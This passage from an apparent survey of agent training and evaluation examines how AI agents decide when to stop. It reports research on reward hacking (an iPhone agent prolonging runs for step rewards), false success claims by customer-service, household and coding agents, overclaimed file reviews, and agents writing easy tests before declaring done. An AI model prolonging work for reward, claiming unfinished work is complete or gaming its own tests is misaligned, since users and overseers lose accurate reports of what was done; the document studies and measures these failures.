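Never stopping still worked better because training had also made the edits more useful. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 1.65 edits per image and reached 72% accuracy. Forcing it to make three edits left accuracy at 72% because it repaired more images but also broke more. A model can also stop too early without any bonus. When Fan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as an outside critic, it accepted 67 of 163 incorrect first images without any edits.

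### When partial credit exceeds the reward for finishing

Partial credit can produce the opposite behavior. Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues (2026), in *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation*, trained agents to operate real iPhone apps on virtual devices. The agent taps, swipes and types until it selects `TASK_COMPLETE` or reaches the 30-step limit. In an early run with GRPO, one judge model gave +1 for every step that seemed to make progress and a second gave +10 for completing the task, with no negative rewards.

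An agent that completes a task in six approved steps earns 16 points, six for the steps and 10 for finishing. Suppose its group also contains three unfinished runs with 18, 22 and 28 approved steps, which earn one point per step. The average reward is 21, and the only successful run has an advantage of −1.09. Training would make that run less likely and would reinforce the longest failure most.

Duan and colleagues report that their agent learned to prolong its runs to collect step rewards, though they don't say how often. They then changed the reward.

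| Event | Early run | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step that makes progress | +1 | +1, with later steps discounted by half each |
| Step that makes no progress | 0 | 0 |
| Acting after the task is complete | 0 | −2 |
| Completing the task and declaring it | +10 | +2 |
| Doing everything possible before a barrier such as a paywall | +5 | +0.5 |
| False claim of completion | 0 | −1 |
| Running out of steps | 0 | −0.75 |

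With the discount of one half, future step rewards add up to at most 2, the same as the reward for completing the task. The reward for the final outcome is not discounted, so a success at step 25 still reinforces the actions at step 2. The penalty for acting after completion directly targets failures to stop, since an agent that has finished gains 2 by declaring the task done and loses 2 by tapping again.

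The revised reward still gives an agent an incentive to claim success on its last step, even when it has probably failed. If it says nothing, it loses 0.75. If it claims success and has probability p of being right, its expected reward is 2p − (1 − p), which is better than −0.75 whenever p is above about 8%. Increasing the penalty for a false claim from 1 to 3 would raise that threshold to 45%.

After two passes through the training tasks, an agent trained with the revised reward completed 32.4% of the tasks in UINavBench, a test on real iOS apps, compared with 21.6% for an agent that received only the final reward. The revised reward also did better on the Android test, 32.8% to 19.8%, but worse on iOSWorld, which uses synthetic apps, 2.3% to 7.5%. These results show that step rewards can speed up learning. They don't isolate the effect of better stopping, and the revised runs also replaced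 GRPO with PPO, an older method in which a second network estimates the reward still to come.

### Collapse when successes are rare

Verma tried to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 real software bugs from SWE-bench. The agent ran shell commands in a sealed container, and an attempt earned 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. Within about 30 updates, the model's outputs shrank to around four tokens, and its entropy, a measure of how varied its next-token choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03. In a harness where a reply without a tool call ends the run, a four-token reply without one is a premature done action.

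Verma interprets the short outputs as a retreat from a task the model could hardly ever complete. The reward can't fully explain this, because it had no length penalty and gave zero to all failures, short or long. The book also offers a more cautious reading, in which nearly all groups gave no signal, the rare successes gave a noisy one, and nothing in the set-up kept the model's choices varied. Under those conditions, a policy can change a lot on little evidence, and the group is unlikely to contain a successful attempt that would reverse the change.

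Later versions changed one part of the recipe at a time. The second added two stabilizing techniques, including a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the outputs no longer collapsed. The fourth added partial credit for activity, such as running commands and producing a change to the code. Rewards within each group now differed, which restored a training signal, but it favoured activity over repair. The sixth version stayed stable for 146 updates without learning to solve new bugs, and only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. Partial credit had turned a model that did almost nothing into one that took many actions with little result, like the iPhone agent that kept tapping.

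### Training the stopping decision itself

All these rewards leave the training method to work out which part of a long attempt deserved the credit. CaRT, the method by Liu and colleagues for deciding when a medical interview has produced enough information, instead trains on individual stopping decisions. Its objective is to maximize the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ · 1{aₜ = terminate} · r(x, yₜ),

where γ is the discount factor, x is the case, yₜ is the diagnosis at step t and r scores the diagnosis. The term 1{aₜ = terminate} equals 1 at the step where the model stops and 0 at every other step. The model therefore earns nothing for asking questions and nothing if it never stops.

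To find good stopping points, Liu and colleagues cut each training conversation off after every answer and had a separate model attempt the diagnosis 50 times from what the patient had said so far. They kept the conversations in which a single answer raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and used the conversation ending with that answer as an example of when to stop. To make an example of when to continue, they had GPT-4o replace the last question, repeatedly if necessary, until the success rate was below 30%.

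The two conversations have the same number of turns, so the model can't tell them apart by length. GPT-4o also wrote an explanation for each decision, and the model learned to produce the explanation before deciding. At most points in an interview, the right choice is to ask another question, so the final set of 4,780 examples included extra early cut-offs and was 80% "continue".

The trained model, which has 3 billion parameters, had a higher diagnostic success rate than the untrained model or one with ordinary fine-tuning. It also beat a rule that always stopped after a fixed number of questions, equal to the trained model's average. Its lead was smaller on skin conditions, which were absent from the training data. On those cases, the untrained and ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse than the fixed rule. On a 2025 mathematics competition, a version that decided when to stop reasoning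 solved more problems than either comparison model and used fewer tokens.

Liu and colleagues tested the medical models on 102 conversations, half of which called for stopping. The untrained model chose correctly whether to stop 57% of the time. Training on paired examples without explanations raised this to 85%, but adding explanations lowered it to 66%. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations did better on the version trained with explanations (77% against 65%), which may mean that explanations help the model generalize. However, that comparison used only about 30 test conversations, so the difference could easily be chance.

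They also tried adding reinforcement learning. The model received +1 for stopping when the success rate was at least 50% or for continuing when it was lower, and −1 otherwise. This reward ignores the continuation value, so at a success rate of 55%, stopping earns +1 even if the next question would raise the rate to 95%. The extra training made interviews longer, although one might expect such a reward to shorten them. In mathematics, the extra training also lengthened the reasoning slightly without improving accuracy.

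CaRT separates stopping from the rest of the agent's work by having another model ask the questions. If one agent learned both to ask questions and to stop, the value of continuing would change as its questions improved, as it did in BAGEL when the agent's edits improved. CaRT's medical evaluation excluded conversations in which the diagnostic success rate never reached 10%, so it didn't test whether the model could recognize when a diagnosis was hopeless.

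### No reward for quitting correctly

In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained customer service agents on both solvable and unsolvable tasks, making the agents' tools fail in controlled ways. In some episodes, retrying the same tool can work, while in others the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool. In the rest, every route to completing the task is blocked, and the right response is a quit action that hands the customer over to a human.

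An agent that completes the task earns 1, minus 0.02 for each turn beyond 12. An agent that fails earns up to 0.3, depending on the share of required actions it carried out. Repeating the same call three times halves the reward, and a fourth repetition reduces it to zero. This avoids two of the distortions described above. The length penalty applies only to completed tasks, so a failure doesn't earn more for being quick. A success at the 25-step limit still earns 0.74, or 0.37 if the agent repeated a call three times, which is more than the maximum for a failure. Partial credit also helps the model learn, because without it all attempts would have had equal rewards on 38% of the training tasks.

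The reward has no positive term for quitting correctly. In a blocked episode, an agent that hands the customer over and an agent that keeps trying both fail the benchmark's check, and only the repetition penalty discourages the agent from continuing to try. In a solvable episode, quitting gives up the reward for completing the task.

Chen and colleagues' grouping may even discourage correct quits. Each group has 16 attempts at one task, eight with working tools and eight with injected failures, and the training code compares all 16 together. If five of the attempts with working tools succeed and none of the others do, an attempt that correctly quits and hands the task over has an advantage of about −0.67, ignoring partial credit. Training would penalize it for doing worse than attempts that had working tools.

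Chen and colleagues left out a reward for quitting because it could encourage the agent to stop prematurely. For example, suppose a success earned 1 and a correct quit earned 0.5, and an agent that has just seen an error believes there is a 60% chance that every route is blocked. Quitting would earn 0.3 on average. Continuing would earn 0.2 if it succeeded half the time in the solvable cases. The agent would therefore maximize its reward by quitting, and it would abandon every solvable task that looked like this one.

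Without that reward, the instruction to hand over only after trying the alternatives came from the prompt. Training seems to have made the agent more persistent. When tested with tool failures and no recovery advice in the prompt, the trained 4-billion-parameter model completed 26.4% of held-out retail tasks, up from 20.1% before training. In one example, the original model handed the customer over after its first call returned a garbled response, although it could have looked the customer up by email. On the same task, the trained model switched tools after an error and completed the exchange. The two runs may have had different injected failures, so the example is only an illustration.

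There is much less evidence on whether agents quit when they should. The agent's handover rate rose from 23.7% before training included blocked episodes to 33.3% in later phases, but Chen and colleagues treat the rate as a diagnostic rather than a measure of correct decisions. The change in task mix alone could explain the rise. Blocked episodes made up a quarter of the final phase, so an agent that had learned nothing would reach 33.3% if it handed over 62% of blocked cases and 23.7% of the others.

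## Measuring stopping errors separately from task errors

A success rate measures how often an agent earned the reward, but not whether its failures came from errors in the task or from stopping at the wrong time. The extra successes of Duan and colleagues' iPhone agents, for example, could have come from better tapping, better-timed stopping or both. To separate the two, an evaluator has to check whether the goal is met during the episode as well as at the end.

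### Success and oracle success

Let g_t be 1 if the goal holds after step t and 0 otherwise, and let T be the last step. An episode is a success if g_T = 1 and the agent ended it properly. An episode is an oracle success if g_t = 1 at any step up to T. The oracle success rate minus the success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but the episode did not count as a success.

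Benchmarks differ on whether an agent must choose to stop in order to succeed. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the task of following written directions so that an episode ends when the robot stops or runs out of steps, and only its final distance from the target counts. A robot that is beside the target when its steps run out therefore succeeds, though it would fail under the rule that Anderson, Chang and colleagues recommended in 2018.

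The table shows ten invented episodes in which a robot has to turn on a lamp and then report the result.

| Episodes | What the robot does | Lamp on at some step | Lamp on at the end | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Turns the lamp on and reports `success` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Turns the lamp on and explores until its steps run out | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 | Turns the lamp on and reports `fail` | Yes | Yes | No |
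| 1 | Turns the lamp on, turns it off again and reports `success` | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Reports `success` before reaching the lamp | No | No | No |
| 1 | Never finds the lamp and runs out of steps | No | No | No |

The success rate is 30% and the oracle success rate is 70%, a gap of 40 points. Half of the gap comes from the two missed stops. The other half comes from one wrong report and one robot that undid its own work, which stopping at the right time would have prevented.

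The gap leaves out the two robots that reported too early. They have the same three entries as the robot that never found the lamp, although one or both might have reached it with a few more steps. If an evaluator blocked their reports and one robot then turned on the lamp, the oracle success rate would rise to 80%. The evaluator could not learn this from recordings of the original episodes, because they end at the report.

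### Scoring the state and the report

VIGIL, the household-robot benchmark by Chen and colleagues, gives each episode two scores. W is 1 if the goal condition holds in the simulated house at the end. B is 1 if W is 1 and the agent's last action was a report whose status matches the state of the house.

The 1,000 episodes divide equally among eight kinds of task. Four are short and each test one ability: clicking on a visible object, approaching an object, finding one that is out of view, or reporting an object's state. The other four combine these abilities over 25 to 40 steps. For example, the robot may have to move an obstacle before it can use something. The agent sees one camera image per step, gets no signal of whether an action worked, and keeps a history of at most 20 turns.

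Chen and colleagues ran 20 models and analyzed ten in detail. Two of the ten, ByteDance's closed model Doubao-Seed-1.8 and the open model InternVL3.5-38B, completed almost the same share of tasks, with W scores of 40.4% and 39.9%. Doubao's B score was 37.1%, so it lost about one in twelve of its completed tasks at the end. InternVL's B score was 17.4%, so it lost more than half.

The table shows these two models and five others. A report is false if the status it gives doesn't match the state of the house. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in each score in a later experiment with extra feedback.

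| Model | W (%) | B (%) | False reports (% of episodes) | Change in W with feedback | Change in B with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 56.4 | 24.6 | +13.9 | +13.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7 | 37.8 | 18.4 | +8.0 | +12.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.0 | 36.2 | 25.5 | +11.3 | +12.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 37.2 | +12.1 | +12.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 | 17.4 | At most 16.5 | −0.6 | +1.5 |
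| GPT-5.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 54.0 | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2 | 21.1 | 69.9 | +2.7 | +0.9 |

InternVL usually failed by running out of steps without reporting. This happened in 66.1% of all episodes, including 201 of the 399 in which the goal condition held. After first reaching the goal, it mostly kept navigating. Gemini did this in only four episodes. For each of the ten models, correct reports came within two steps of reaching the goal, on average, so the missed stops don't look like reports that came slightly too late.

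Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 mostly failed in the opposite way, by making false reports. Claude made more than three for every correct one. Across the ten models, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress, not even by moving closer to the target. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the models misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the episode. Guesses made just before the steps ran out can explain only some of the false reports, at least for Claude, which averaged 6.8 steps per episode out of an average budget of at least 15.

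Chen and colleagues warn against using W − B alone to measure reliability. By that measure, Claude and Gemini look similar, with gaps of 4.1 and 1.3 points. But on ordinary tasks, an agent that reports success in every episode would have a gap of zero even if 90% of its reports were false, because it loses none of its completed tasks. The gap also cannot exceed W, which hides stopping errors on hard tasks. InternVL completed only 1.6% of the tasks that involve moving an obstacle, so its gap there could not exceed 1.6 points.

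B has a related weakness, because it penalizes a false report no more than silence. Doubao made about as many false reports as correct ones. If each false report subtracted as many points as a correct one adds, Doubao's average score would be 0.371 − 0.372, or about zero. InternVL's would be at least 0.174 − 0.165, also about zero, and Doubao's lead would disappear. Such a penalty is reasonable wherever somebody acts on the report, as users of coding and customer-service agents do.

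An agent can stop at the right moment and still make an error, such as reporting that an open cabinet is closed. In the tasks that only ask for an object's state, nine of the ten models met the world-state condition more than 80% of the time, but B was 5 to 31 points lower than W. For GPT-5.4, W was 92.8% and B was 72.0%.

### Does better execution fix the reports?

An agent that repeatedly walks into a table may run out of steps before it can make its report. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by adding two yes-or-no signals after each action, one for an object out of reach and one for a blocked path. Neither signal indicates whether the task is complete. A physical robot would get similar information from its own sensors.

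Gemini, Doubao and the two Qwen models in the table gained 12 to 13 points of B. The other six models gained 3 points or less. Chen and colleagues conclude that better execution helps models whose reports already match the state of the house, because those models correctly report the additional tasks they complete.

That conclusion needs some care, because the six models that gained little in B also gained at most 4.5 points in W, so they had few new completed tasks to report correctly. InternVL is more informative because it already had many completed tasks without a correct report. Its average number of blocked moves per episode fell from 11.9 to 7.4, but the gap between W and B narrowed by only about two points, so wasted moves can't have been the main reason it didn't report.

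For Qwen3.6-27B, they seem to have been part of the reason. Its B rose by more than its W, and the share of episodes without a report fell by 17.6 points. Claude's false reports fell by 23 points and its episodes grew from 6.8 to 10.8 steps, but its B rose by less than one point, so it had become slower to claim success without completing many more tasks.

### Letting the agent continue

VIGIL scores each episode at the point where the agent ended it. To measure the effect of a premature done action, an evaluator has to remove the agent's control over stopping and let it continue. *AlphaNav* (Ul Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) did this with a small model (2 billion parameters) that follows written directions. The tests used a version of Room-to-Room in which the robot moves 25 centimeters or turns 15 degrees at a time.

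At each decision, the model estimates the direction of the route and the probability that the goal is near. A controller turns the estimated direction into movements and stops the robot when the probability exceeds 0.9. As in the original, the robot has to stop within three meters of the goal. The test had 1,839 episodes in 11 buildings that were not in the training data.

The main trained copy of the model succeeded in 53.6% of episodes. Its oracle success rate was 62.2%, which suggests that bad stopping lowered its success rate by 8.6 points. Ul Karim and colleagues kept the model's navigation but replaced its stop decision with a rule that ends the episode once the robot is within 1.5 meters of the goal. Success rose by 18.9 points to 72.5%. This is 10.3 points above the original oracle success rate, so in at least a tenth of all episodes the robot had stopped before coming within three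 meters of the goal and would have reached it by continuing.

Ul Karim and colleagues could not recover this gain by changing the 0.9 threshold. A lower threshold doesn't affect the robot's path before it stops, so they could replay the recorded episodes to see where each lower threshold would have ended them. Averaged over three trained copies, success was 53.3% at 0.9, 52.9% at 0.8, 51.6% at 0.6 and 48.5% at 0.3. Choosing the best threshold for each building with hindsight raised the main copy's success to only 54.7%, an improvement equal to 6% of the gain from oracle stopping.

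A lower threshold can only stop the robot sooner, so it could help only in the 8.9% of episodes where the robot passed within three meters of the goal and failed anyway. In another 34.0%, the robot stopped without having made any decision within three meters of the goal, so those runs needed to be longer.

Replays can't test thresholds above 0.9 because the recordings end where the robot stopped. Ul Karim and colleagues report no live runs with a higher threshold. A stricter threshold would prevent some false stops but also some correct ones, since the probabilities that triggered a stop averaged 0.955 and only 55.6% of the stops were within three meters of the goal.

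The stop estimate performed badly even though it ranked decisions well. Given one decision near the goal and one far from it, the model assigned the higher probability to the near one 89% of the time. But an episode contains about 26 decisions, and one false stop ends it. If the chance of a false stop were 2% per decision, a robot that needed 25 decisions to reach the goal would stop early 40% of the time.

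Better calibrated probabilities didn't help either. Ul Karim and colleagues trained a variant with a stronger emphasis on stopping, which halved the average difference between predicted and observed probabilities. The variant succeeded in 53.2% of episodes, compared with 53.6% for the original, and stopped more than five meters from the goal in 33.3%, compared with 32.9%.

They also replaced the model's route with a perfect one, both with and without the oracle stop. The table gives the success rates.

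| | Model's own stop | Oracle stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own route | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| Oracle route | 84.6% | 99.7% |

Navigation errors do more harm than stopping errors, since a perfect route adds 31.0 points and a perfect stop adds 18.9. Making both changes adds 46.1 points, less than the 49.9-point sum of the separate gains, so the two changes fix some of the same failures. Ul Karim and colleagues attribute 41% of failures to the stop decision. By the same arithmetic, the route accounts for 67%, and the two shares add up to more than 100%.

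The 72.5% also partly reflects luck, not only what better judgment could achieve, because a robot with up to 500 moves may wander past the goal by chance and the oracle will stop it there. Anderson, Chang and colleagues wanted to exclude this kind of accidental success when they asked for a done action.

### What a recording leaves out

Running every agent again with an oracle stop is expensive, so some evaluators estimate its effect from recorded runs. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 870 simulated household tasks, such as finding and turning off a running faucet. The same rule-based program carries out every model's commands, so differences in motor skill don't affect the results. An agent succeeds only if it calls `stop` when every goal condition holds. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 42.1% of tasks, compared with 95.4% for people using the same interface.

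Wei and colleagues counted the failed episodes in which all the goal conditions had been met at some step. Stopping at the first such step would have made these episodes successes and raised the success rate by 9.0 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra would have risen to 53.8%. The weakest model, Molmo2-ER-4B, would have risen from 2.6% to 12.4%, so it succeeded in only about a fifth of the episodes in which it reached the goal.

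Wei and colleagues call this figure an upper bound on the gain from perfect stopping, but they note that it excludes agents that stopped before reaching the goal. If perfect stopping also means not stopping too soon, the figure is a lower bound. Between 30% and 55% of failed episodes ended in such an early stop, with the agent calling `stop` while some goal condition was unmet. The rest ended when the budget ran out.

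For GPT-6 Astra, early stops made up 30.0% of failures, or about 17% of all episodes. Perfect stopping would have added between 11.7 and about 29 points. The upper figure assumes that every agent that stopped early would have gone on to finish the task. For Molmo2-ER-4B, the range is much wider, from 9.8 points to more than 60. The true value is probably near the bottom of that range, because few of the model's runs reached the goal.

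Wei and colleagues call any `stop` with an unmet condition premature, even if the agent had met every condition and then broken one before stopping. The recording shows that such an agent stopped too late. It belongs to both groups, so the upper ends of these ranges are slightly too high.

Experiments that change the agent can show how much of the range is achievable. Wei and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B, which succeeded on 18.5% of tasks, a record of unmet requirements and a check of the images before and after each action. The share of episodes that stopped early fell by 18.9 points, but the share that ran out of budget rose by 13.6 points, and success rose by only 5.4 points. The agent often spent the extra time searching and checking without finishing.

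They then added limits on exploration and repeated attempts. Early stops fell by almost the same amount, 18.6 points, but this time success rose by 18.8 points. Preventing an early stop helps only if the agent uses the extra steps well, so counting early stops alone would have missed the difference between the two versions.

Some of the errors come from not knowing whether an action worked. When Wei and colleagues told the unmodified agents after each action whether it had its intended effect, success rose by 6.8 to 12.4 points. Telling them the true state of every visible object raised it by only 2.1 to 3.6 points. Feedback on whether an action worked is much more directly relevant to deciding when to stop than VIGIL's warnings about reach and blocked paths, because an agent that knows which actions worked can track what remains to be done.

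### When the agent ends the run itself

A log of how episodes ended is easier to collect than a record of the goal at every step, but can be misleading. Mind2Act World is a benchmark of 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as sorting items from a conveyor or building a bridge for a toy car. In *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran three general-purpose models on 900 episodes each, with at most 150 decisions per episode.

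| | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Gemini-4-Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped | 460 | 385 | 829 |
| Environment set a completion flag | 336 | 134 | 65 |
| Decisions ran out | 29 | 286 | 0 |
| Simulated time ran out | 75 | 94 | 6 |
| Evaluators decided by hand | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Successful episodes* | *311* | *59* | *42* |

Gemini ended 92% of its episodes itself, after about 33 decisions on average, and succeeded in fewer than 5%. DeepSeek used 112 decisions on average and reached the decision limit in almost a third of its episodes. A higher limit might help DeepSeek but would do little for Gemini.

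Only one of GPT-6 Astra's 460 self-chosen stops was a success, on a task that was already complete when the model stopped. The environment ends most successful episodes before the model can, which leaves mainly unfinished ones for the model to end. The success rate of these stops therefore doesn't measure how well the model judges completion, and the counts provide almost no information about missed stops.

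The environment's completion flag doesn't prove success, because a separate evaluator awards the score. DeepSeek had 134 flagged episodes but only 59 successes of any kind, so at least 75 flagged episodes were not successes. The same is true of at least 26 of GPT-6 Astra's flagged episodes.

It is also unclear how many of GPT-6 Astra's 459 unsuccessful stops were mistakes. In 264 of them, it had used no more than 100 of its 150 decisions, so it had at least 50 left to try again. But Huang and colleagues traced 289 of the 459 to errors in physical execution, and the model often stopped after the motion planner had rejected the positions it specified. Stopping was a mistake if another grip or angle would have worked, but not if the robot had already knocked over the dominoes it was meant to line up.

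The published table also combines stops that claimed success with stops that gave up, under the label "agent stopped". This category includes both an agent that falsely says "done" beside a half-built bridge and one that honestly reports that it cannot reach the last piece.

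## Agents that report success on unfinished work

A false success is an agent's claim that it completed a task when the state of the environment shows that it didn't. For example, a customer-service agent might fail to issue a refund but tell the customer that the refund is on its way. If the agent instead reports that it failed, which is an honest failure, the customer knows to try again or ask a person. Both outcomes get a reward of zero on a benchmark, but the false success is worse for the customer. Nothing prompts a retry or a check, so the refund stays unpaid until somebody notices that the money never came.

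Even a false claim that the user catches takes work to undo. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, traced 286 cases from real coding sessions in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent conceded the point. Sorting out a case took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time (median 5.6), not counting the time the user spent reading and testing.

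### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 recorded runs by eight model families from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In 1,730 of these runs, the environment did not end in the required state.

Advani sorted these failures by checking the agent's closing message against two lists of phrases. The first list contained claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been", and the second contained admissions, handovers and open questions, such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed". A run was a false success if its message matched only the first list, an honest failure if it matched only the second, and ambiguous if it matched both or neither. Human readers reviewed 200 sampled runs in full, half labeled false success and half honest failure, and agreed with the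 label in 91.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Advani reports that agents claimed success in 45–48% of failed airline and retail runs. The share of success claims that are false matters more to a customer. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, that share is 11% or 12% in airline and retail and about 0.4% in telecom.

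Some of these claims may be partly true. The words "has been" are enough to match the claims list, so an agent that correctly reports one refund but fails to issue a second gets the same label as an agent that issued none.

In the telecom tasks, unlike those in the other two domains, the simulated user can also act on the environment and inspect it, for example by looking at the phone that the agent is trying to repair. If the agent announces a repair that didn't work, the user can object before the episode ends. Advani offers this explanation only as a hypothesis, because it rests on one domain with 15 false successes. Uncertain labels can't explain the difference, since telecom's share would be only 21% even if every ambiguous failure were a false success. But the telecom tasks may differ in other ways, and agents completed 89% of them, compared with 78% in the other two domains.

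The share of failures that ended in false success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before it acts. In Qwen's false successes, the written reasoning explained why the action should have worked, then moved straight to informing the customer without checking the environment. Reasoning didn't prevent false claims in Qwen, though one model isn't enough evidence to conclude that reasoning causes them.

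Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. These agents finish by writing `success` or `fail` to a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Two of the four agent designs wrote `success` every time they finished, and Advani left them out. In the other two, the agent wrote `success` in 75.8% of the failed runs that recorded a status.

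That figure omits runs that stopped without writing a status. If all of those failed too, the share falls to about 49%. About 71% of the `success` entries from these two designs were false. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the exact rates don't carry over to current agents.

On AppWorld, agents falsely claimed success in 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents made an average of 23 calls to the apps before falsely claiming success and 37 before admitting failure. On hard tasks, they made 51 before falsely claiming success and 34 before admitting failure. Some agents seem to stop early because the task looks simple, while others work for a long time and then falsely claim success.

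### False claims by newer models

The problem persists in newer models. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act as patient advocates over many steps. Of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome. Most of the agents that finished early had started the work, and only 3% of the early finishes contained no operations.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. They compared each report with a log of what the agent had read. A file counted as covered if the log contained even one line unique to it. Under this lenient standard, agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent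 explicitly claimed that the review was complete. In 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it.

The table shows four of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention a gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
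| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

More than half of Grok-4.6's reports left the user to assume that the review was complete, though the model would look honest in a test that counted only explicit false claims.

Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

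These rates come from five demanding scenarios. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce false claims. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

The best evidence from ordinary use is a random sample of 435 work reports that Yang and colleagues drew from real coding sessions. In 37% of the reports, they found at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. That figure includes errors such as a wrong file count in an otherwise finished job, so it isn't a rate of false success. Among 339 claims that users had challenged, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

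Most of the false claims of success in VIGIL came from household robots that had made no progress, but coding agents have often done real work before they make such a claim. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after uploading the result to the wrong repository, which left the change request the user cared about unchanged.

### Why LLM judges miss false successes

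An operator who can't inspect the environment might use another language model to read the run and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five judge models with five prompts on about 300 tau2-bench runs. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and no combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65.

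Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 with the message included, and adding the full task specification, including the expected actions, raised that only to 0.63.

The judges seem to have relied on the agent's wording. When Advani compared failed runs, the judges gave the higher failure score to the run in which the agent admitted failure 70% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and prompt. An admission is good evidence of failure, so the judges were right to score it that way, but they also wrongly treated a confident ending as good evidence of success.

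Advani also tested judges on AppWorld, where the best score was 0.54. This result can't support Advani's conclusion that the judges failed, because the test compared false successes with honest failures, and the agent had therefore failed in all 200 runs. A perfect judge would have called every run incomplete with full confidence and scored 0.5.

A much simpler classifier did better on tau2-bench. It learned which words and word pairs appear in false successes and scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. If a company could review 10% of its runs by hand, the classifier would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms. It also depends on the vocabulary of one business, so its score fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or vice versa.

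Advani's judges are now old models, and a current model does better when it checks individual claims against the agent's records. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra coding reports with the record of each session and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They then gave it a procedure, based on common reporting errors, that required it to identify each claim and look for evidence. With this procedure, it found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of those it flagged were unfaithful. The same research team wrote the procedure and labeled the reports, so another team's labels might give a lower score.

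### Plans that the agent reads as finished work

Premature done actions were already common in early web agents. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested agents built on models such as GPT-4 on live websites. Sometimes an agent planned an action, failed to carry it out, and then mistook the plan in its history for a completed action. This can happen because many harnesses include the agent's earlier reasoning in the prompt along with the results of its actions.

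Other agents got stuck and lowered their standard for completion. One had to track a rebate on the website of Menards, an American hardware chain. It reached the "Track Your Rebate" page and stopped without filling in the form. It said the task was finished because it had guided the user to the correct section.

Pan and colleagues don't count how often each of these errors occurred. They report an experiment in which a second module, also running on GPT-4, reviewed the agent's progress and decided when the task was complete. Agents with this module succeeded on 13.8% of 130 tasks, compared with 16.9% for agents that worked up to a step limit. The difference is only four tasks, and the module also added its comments to the agent's memory, which could itself have lowered the success rate.

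In the recent coding sessions, misremembered actions were a minor cause. Of the 339 challenged claims that Yang and colleagues classified, only 13 misstated what the agent had done or changed. In 56, the agent had taken a real intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent rebuilt a plug-in and tested it against a mock version of its host program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next try.

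### Easy tests

An agent can also choose tests that are too easy. Fu describes this in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, based on experience training large coding agents with reinforcement learning. The agent speculates in its reasoning about which tests the evaluation will probably run. It then writes a couple of easy tests and emits the done action as soon as its code passes them, without testing the harder cases.

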